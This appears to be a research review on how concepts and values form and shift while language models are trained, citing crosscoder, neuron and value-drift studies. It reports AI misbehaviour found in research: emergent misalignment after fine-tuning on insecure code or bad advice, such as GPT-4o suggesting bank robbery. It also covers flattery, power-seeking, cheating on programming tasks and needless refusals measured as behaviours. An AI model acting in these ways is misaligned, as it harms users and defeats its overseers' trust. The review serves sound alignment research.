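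Ge and colleagues report that most features, once formed, remained present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. Since only 21 of the 32 checkpoints date from step 1,000 or later, a feature that formed at step 1,000 must have lasted almost to the end of training to reach that figure. However, a feature's role could change while it lasted. In sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", three features mark the phrase between the noun and the verb, and different ones contributed most at different points in training.

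The features' directions also changed. A typical feature's direction before step 1,000 was almost at right angles to its direction afterwards, though after that step it rotated more slowly. A probe fitted early in training to track a value could stop working because the concept's direction had changed, even if the concept and its value were intact.

### Concepts that do not yet affect the output

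*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network can have a concept before its behaviour shows it. A language model's last step is to multiply its final activations by a matrix called the readout, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The network has to learn this matrix too. For example, after 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", but the same activations gave "are" when multiplied by the readout from the end of training.

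One study applied a crosscoder to the rows of the readout instead of to activations. In all three Pythia models studied, the readout changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, about 1% of the way through training. In Pythia-160M, all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals, became detectable in the rows by step 1,000. OLMo-2-7B also seemed to reorganise early, but that result could have been due to chance.

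At step 512 of training Pythia-6.9B, a simple classifier could tell almost without error from the activations whether a subject was singular or plural. The model still chose verbs at chance, even with the readout from any intermediate checkpoint. To test whether a slow readout causes such delays, the researchers trained small networks whose readouts learned at different speeds. A faster readout reorganised sooner and closed the gap between what the activations contained and what the output expressed. The networks' final performance was almost the same.

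The borrowed readouts give less certain evidence. With the final readout, accuracy on agreement at step 1,000 rose from 80% to 92.5%, but it fell to 56.6% when the researchers rotated that readout to align with the original. Some of the improvement therefore depends on how the two matrices are oriented.

Research on grokking had already shown that a general solution can grow inside a small network before it affects performance. He and colleagues add that part of the delay can arise in the last step alone. There could be a similar delay in how a network evaluates things. It might represent two kinds of thing differently well before it treats them differently, so a test of its choices would make the change seem later than it was.

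### Splits that come from the tool

When a crosscoder or autoencoder shows one feature giving way to two, the network may have split a concept, or the tool may have described an unchanged concept differently. The clearest evidence for the second possibility comes from applying autoencoders of different sizes to one finished network. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied features that detect a word's first letter. A single feature in a small autoencoder often becomes two or more in a larger one. Researchers call this feature splitting, but the network itself cannot have split a concept, because it is the same in both cases.

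The paper tests for splitting by predicting the first letter from one feature and then from the best two. If the second feature improves the prediction by more than a set amount, the concept counts as split. The concept for the letter L was split by this test, but the second feature made little difference for N. Splitting was more common in autoencoders that used fewer features at a time.

A related problem is feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which can fail to activate on "lion" because another feature covers that word. The penalty on active features encourages this. Suppose only berries can be matte, and a network represents a matte berry as the sum of a "berry" direction and a "matte" direction. A dictionary with those two directions needs two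 active features to reconstruct the activations for a matte berry, while a dictionary with "berry" and a combined "matte berry" direction reconstructs them equally well with one. The penalty therefore favors the second dictionary, even though its "berry" feature doesn't activate on matte berries.

If "berry" pushed the network towards approaching things, the combined feature would also push it towards approaching matte berries, because its direction includes the one for "berry". Someone who used only the "berry" feature to check what the network values could wrongly conclude that matte berries had lost that influence.

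Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders that were identical except for their random starting weights. The two autoencoders in a pair shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M and only 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any other. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, and an older type of autoencoder shared a larger fraction.

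In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model, to examine which features fail to recur. On average, a feature reappeared in another autoencoder about 75% of the time. Most features recurred nearly always, and a smaller group hardly ever did. Removing some of the recurring features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

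Taken together, the unstable features covered nearly the same region of activation space in every autoencoder, so they were not just noise. But each autoencoder divided that region differently. Their descriptions were also more likely to be about the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable features.

The early detectors of word pieces in Pythia call for caution because they belong to the type of feature that varied most in GPT-2. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders from three random starting points, and all of them reconstructed the activations well. But two dictionaries can do this equally well with different features. The broad shift from word pieces to grammatical classes is easier to trust than the history of any one feature.

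Ge and colleagues argue that crosscoders should seldom split a feature that stays the same across checkpoints, because duplicates would waste space in the dictionary. They did find a few such splits among very active features, where the duplicates had similar meanings and directions but slightly different patterns of activity. The argument is strongest when the dictionary is short of space, since a very large one could hold more duplicates.

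*Learning to Read Out* suggests that the measured amount of fading depends much more on the tool than the timing of the reorganisation does. He and colleagues fitted 21 dictionaries to Pythia's readout, and the reorganisation fell in the same period in 20 of them and in an adjacent period in the other. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed, but this share fell to 0.02% when the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256. Most of the fading was therefore specific to the start of training, and what faded may have been left over from the random starting weights. This makes it weak evidence that networks drop concepts that had been useful.

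### Reading single neurons

Researchers could avoid these problems by studying a network's own neurons, which keep their place throughout training and can be found without fitting a dictionary. Most researchers had given up on this because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons has to pack several concepts into each neuron.

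Several papers from 2026 challenge that view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing how a model computes something takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that about 7% more have two related jobs.

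Cammarata also describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. A small image network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds. This difference between networks resembles a split, but no single network divided its car neuron.

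A value could spread to new cases through a neuron like the one for "iy". A neuron in a language model affects later layers by adding a fixed vector, scaled by its activation. If that vector made the model more favourable towards whatever activated the neuron, the effect would extend to "do it yourself" as soon as the neuron began to respond to it. Further training could change the vector, or other neurons could offset it. Until then, the model would apply the old value to the new cases without having learned it from them.

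In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Some neurons that respond to unrelated inputs make the same contribution each time. One added the name "John" both for the author of a Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

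The evidence does not show how many concepts a neuron holds. Cammarata says that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model's specialised sections raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They also acknowledge that some neurons have several distinct roles.

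inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9%, but the number they needed for each token grew. In the Gemma 3 family it rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Some models also send each token to a few groups of neurons chosen for it, and in two of these, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from that sorting. These findings make a network harder to read neuron by neuron, but they don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job.

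Concepts can also be spread across neurons even if each neuron is easy to describe. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented related concepts. A researcher who watched one neuron could therefore see it start to represent something else while other neurons still represented the original concept. A reported split in a concept is most convincing when it appears both in the neurons and in features from several independently trained dictionaries, and when switching off each part affects different cases.

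### How this differs from growing and pruning a Bayesian model

A network trained by gradients adjusts all its weights slightly after each batch of examples, in the direction that reduces its errors. A new distinction grows if it helps, but no single step adds it to the network. Training doesn't compare the evidence for a model with an extra concept and a model without one, as a Bayesian agent does when it meets a white berry.

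The network usually has a fixed number of units from the start, somewhat like an active inference agent with spare states, but this number doesn't set a clear limit on the number of concepts. The activations that Ge and colleagues studied in Pythia-160M have 768 dimensions, and their largest dictionary described them with 98,304 features. The dispute about superposition is partly about how many of those features are concepts that the network itself uses.

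Neural networks also remove concepts differently. Weight decay has a Bayesian interpretation, since penalising the squares of the weights is equivalent to assuming beforehand that they are probably near zero. In the grokking experiment it removed the memorised answers, much as a complexity penalty would. But it acts on each weight at every step, without testing whether the data favour a model that lacks a particular concept. It also has no equivalent of the 16-nat threshold that kept one simulated agent from committing too early.

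The berry agent can store the counts behind "red berry" and return to them if a merge turns out badly. A network overwrites its weights without keeping a record of what it has dropped, so its developers would need a saved checkpoint to recover an old concept exactly. A crosscoder fitted to old and new checkpoints identifies which features the two have in common, which is part of what de Blanc's map between models does. It matches features by when they are active, so it could miss a change in how the network uses them.

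The old concept may also still be in the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined methods that train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A concept that has stopped affecting behaviour could do so again under other conditions, just as a rat's fear can return after extinction.

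When an agent splits "red berry", it can stop to work out what each part is worth. A network has no such pause, which is the main difference for values. Training changes the concept and any value attached to it together, a little at every step. If the training data don't show how to value one of the new parts, its value will depend on which weights it happens to share with other concepts.

The studies of language models in this area traced how features affect simple predictions, such as which verb agrees with a subject or which person's name completes a sentence. Such predictions are a poor substitute for values, but the same method would work on values. Researchers could replace the right and wrong answers with two options for a model to choose between, and measure how much each feature shifts the choice at successive checkpoints. If a concept faded but the preference it supported remained,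 they could look for the features that had taken over.

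## Values measured while language models are trained

After pretraining has taught a language model to predict text, developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to many instructions. Preference optimisation often follows. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. Researchers can save checkpoints during both stages and test what opinions each one expresses in its answers.

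### Measuring a value from stated opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured language models' values during training with 550 questions on which people's values differ, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

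The paper defines a model's value on a topic as these three probabilities, each averaged over all its answers. If the average probability of support for immigration rises from 0.2 to 0.5 during a stage of training, the value has drifted by 0.3. The researchers also recorded how much of the stage had passed before a probability came close to its highest or lowest point.

The labels seem reliable. GPT-4o's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 92% of a sample of 100 answers, and another model's labels matched GPT-4o's on 93% of 25,000 answers.

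A stated opinion is closest to an evaluative response, and it may differ from what the model would do. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compared how the open model OLMo-3 judged moral scenarios with how it acted in them. The option that broke a moral rule got a higher probability when the model acted than when it judged, both before and after post-training. The size of the gap before post-training is uncertain because the same test format gave a misleading result for the first fine-tuned checkpoint.

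### What each stage of training changed

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and chatbots, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that a language model wrote.

The choice of dataset had a large effect. On immigration, the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 when trained on WildChat but only 0.01 when trained on Alpaca, which raised its probability of support by 0.15. These shifts matched the most common stance among each dataset's examples related to the test questions, although neither dataset's makers set out to teach opinions about immigration. Of those examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

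The shift towards neutrality was nearly complete after 9% of the training on WildChat. That is roughly 500 of 6,000 steps by the paper's settings, about when the researchers saved their first checkpoint. Some of this early change may come from the model learning to answer questions at all, since a pretrained model just continues a text. Refusals also counted as neutral. In a sample of 500 neutral examples from WildChat, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced view, so a model trained on them may have learned to avoid the subject without adopting a moderate opinion.

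The researchers then applied three methods of preference optimisation:

- **PPO** trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer. The language model learns to score well with it, and pays a penalty for moving far from its fine-tuned version.
- **DPO** has no separate reward model. It directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the fine-tuned version as a reference.
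- **SimPO** makes no comparison with the fine-tuned version, and mostly stops adjusting once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

Bhatia and colleagues report little or no drift in values with two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They suggest this is because the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in style but seldom in the values they express. To test this, they had a model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones.

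The table shows how far the stance probabilities moved. The last two columns are for the smaller Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat.

| Method and topic | Support, after UltraFeedback | Support, after training to support | Opposition, after training to oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, abortion | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| PPO, immigration | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| PPO, climate action | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
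| DPO, abortion | +0.07 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| DPO, immigration | +0.02 | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| DPO, climate action | +0.01 | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| SimPO, abortion | +0.11 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| SimPO, immigration | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| SimPO, climate action | +0.27 | +0.24 | +0.02 |

The explanation fits DPO well, because ordinary data barely moved support while data with a clear contrast in values moved it a great deal. It fits SimPO and PPO less well. SimPO raised support for immigration and climate action about as much with ordinary data as with data designed to raise it, and PPO shifted support further with the ordinary data. A drift of 0.27 is also hard to call minimal, since fine-tuning on Alpaca had moved support for immigration by only 0.15.

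Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens a stance the fine-tuned model already favours but moves it only partway towards one it doesn't. The immigration figures fit this, but opposition to abortion rose by 0.90 from a very low starting point. They attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned version, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. Even with the usual penalty, PPO raised another fine-tuned model's opposition to progressive economic and social policies by 0.54, compared with 0.31 for DPO. So fine-tuning often sets most of a model's stated values, but later training can change them substantially, depending on the data, the method and the starting model.

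### Safety behaviour in Gemini

In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda found a similar pattern in much larger models. They fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Google's own data mixture, then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

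The fine-tuned and released versions scored similarly on most of the tests. These covered moral dilemmas, unsafe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless requests, and cheating on a programming task. The researchers also compared the models' behaviour on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. These tests measure what a model does as well as what it says, so they reflect its goals more closely than a survey of opinions would.

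The result suggests that later training added little to these behaviours, but it doesn't separate the effects of fine-tuning and pretraining. Google DeepMind's readers asked about this distinction, and one suggested that the company's reinforcement learning for safety might simply be weak. The researchers warn against applying the finding to other model families.

### Three ways a concept and its value can change

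Neither study shows whether or how the models' concepts changed. A model that becomes more favourable to immigration may have kept the same concept of immigration and evaluate it differently, or it may now group different things under that concept.

Suppose the berry agent values red berries at 10. Further training could have three outcomes:

- **The value changes and the concept stays.** The agent picks out the same berries as red but now avoids them.
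- **The concept changes and the value stays.** "Red berry" widens to include pink berries, and the agent values everything it covers at 10.
- **Both change.** The concept widens, and the agent comes to value what it covers at 3.

To tell these apart, researchers need to measure the concept and the value separately, without counting a rotated direction as a changed concept.

### Old concepts with new effects on behaviour

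In 2024 Lee and colleagues reported that preference training had made a language model less toxic by teaching it to bypass the directions that produce toxic text, without removing them. This is a case of the first outcome, and it resembles how a rat's fear survives extinction. Later studies have found the reverse, in which training brings an unwanted concept into use.

One such case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and the models began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. After training on incorrect advice about cars, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to someone who needed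 money quickly.

To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the model's activations for pretraining text. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 most promising. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and subtracted it from the misaligned models' activations to see whether their answers improved.

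The most powerful feature was called the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other leading features concerned sarcasm.

GPT-4o therefore already had a concept of such characters and tended to behave like them when the feature was strongly active. Fine-tuning made the feature active when the model answered ordinary questions. If the concept is the type of character and the value is the model's tendency to act like one, then fine-tuning changed the value but not the concept. One could also say that the concept widened to cover the assistant itself, so both changed.

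The method is also more likely to find old concepts than new ones, because an autoencoder trained on activations for pretraining text may have no feature for a concept that fine-tuning created. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

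Fine-tuning the model on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to almost eliminate the misalignment, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. But a model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than one retrained on secure code, and some other bad behaviours did not fully return to their original level. Good answers on the main test therefore do not show that retraining has undone every change.

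Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the persona before fine-tuning began, so fine-tuning could not have created whatever was found. Nadaf gave the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers, described as coming from either a reckless or a cautious speaker, so the differences in its activations reflected who was speaking and not what they said. These differences were similar across four unrelated topics, which suggests that the model used a shared representation of reckless speakers.

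When Nadaf removed this part of the activations throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random part of the same size had no effect. Adding the persona to a model without the harmful fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. These results are stronger evidence that the concept came first and that broad misalignment depended on it.

However, removing the persona also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked more than the spread of misalignment. The evidence comes from one model that had already been post-trained, so it does not show whether the persona formed during pretraining. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the finished model's weights, but all three failed to remove the misalignment.

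### Moral concepts and refusal

Other studies have followed moral concepts from pretraining into post-training. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined 25 checkpoints of OLMo-3 and found, at each one, a small set of directions that distinguish moral content from neutral text.

These directions were close to their final pretraining form early on, with a cosine similarity of 0.869 after 1,000 steps and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages barely changed them. A simple classifier could identify moral content perfectly at every checkpoint, which suggests the concept survived the rotation, but the test was too easy to reveal a small loss. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that post-training alters moral structure selectively but does not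 introduce it.

Refusal, by contrast, seems to be largely a product of post-training. Reblitz-Richardson found a direction for refusal by comparing activations for requests that the finished model refuses with those for requests it answers. This direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model, and the similarity did not grow during the last stage of pretraining.

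Refusal is an evaluative response to a request, so this roughly matches the first outcome. The model could already recognise moral content, and post-training taught it to respond to some of that content by refusing. In OLMo-3, refusals depended mainly on whether a request seemed harmful and little on the model's wider moral knowledge. A model could therefore keep all its moral concepts while its refusals depended on only one of them.

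### Features that appear with chat training

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that chat training adds. They used a crosscoder to compare the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

Most of the thousands of features that the crosscoder first seemed to find only in the chat model were artefacts of the penalty on active features. A concept that the pretrained model already had can look new in two ways. If the pretrained model uses the concept only weakly, the penalty can shrink the concept's direction in that model to zero. The crosscoder can also describe one shared concept with different features in the two models.

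Minder and colleagues checked for this by testing how well each supposedly new feature explained the pretrained model's activations. They largely solved the problem by training a second crosscoder that keeps a fixed average number of the strongest features active instead of penalising their size. Some of its chat-specific features responded to requests for harmful instructions, requests based on stereotypes, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings.

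These features influenced what the model wrote. The researchers ranked 3,176 features by how specific they were to the chat model, added the top half to the pretrained model's activations, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over the first nine words or word pieces they measured, this closed 50% of the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own, compared with 6% for the bottom half. Over whole answers, the complete set of features closed only 59% of the gap, so the crosscoder missed much of what chat training had changed.

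If these concepts are new, both the concepts and the responses changed. But Minder and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has begun to respond to different things. The comparison also uses only two versions of the model, so it can't show whether the concept or the response changed first.

### Following both through the same training

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They further trained four post-trained models on mathematics or programming. They tested 15 kinds of behaviour, and for seven concepts, including refusal, flattery and power-seeking, they also measured a direction in the model's activations.

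To find each direction, the researchers compared average activations for examples that show the behaviour with those for examples that show its opposite. They then divided the distance between the two averages after training by the distance before. For refusal in one model, the ratio was 0.87, meaning that the averages had moved 13% closer together.

Supervised fine-tuning changed behaviour by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check changed it by 1.5. Fine-tuning also changed the concept directions more. It moved the averages closer together for some concepts, such as refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved the distances between them. A penalty for departing from the original model reduced fine-tuning's effect on both behaviour and the concept directions.

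Across checkpoints, changes in distance correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts. The correlations ranged in size from 0.57 for cooperation with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. This looks like the third outcome, in which both change together.

However, these concepts are not clearly separate from the values. The refusal direction comes from the model's own refusals, so it is bound to be related to how the model refuses. A concept such as "weapon" would be a better test, because a model can recognise weapons whether or not it refuses to discuss them. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble one another, and longer training could change both measures without either affecting the other.

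The second outcome, in which the concept changes and the value stays, has the least evidence. Elcock and colleagues found a hint of it during fine-tuning, when some behaviours, such as flattery, worsened early and then partly recovered, while the model's activations kept moving away from where they started. The model's behaviour may therefore have returned towards its old level through a different internal process. But an overall shift in activations doesn't show that the concept of flattery itself changed.

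Sometimes neither concepts nor values change much, as in most of Elcock's reinforcement learning runs. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics and on questions about images barely moved most concepts in activation space, although a few became more sharply defined. They measured the concepts' shape and position, which do not reveal how the model evaluates what the concepts cover.

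A limited search found no 2026 experiment that tracked both a concept and a separately measured value attached to it through the same training run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a similar experiment as a next step, which would track a model's personas and answers together during harmful fine-tuning and compare them with those of a model trained on harmless data. Researchers could use Bhatia's method to measure the values in such a study. If they repeated one of Bhatia's training runs and fitted a crosscoder to its checkpoints, they could see whether the model's features for immigration changed before its opinions did, afterwards or not at all.
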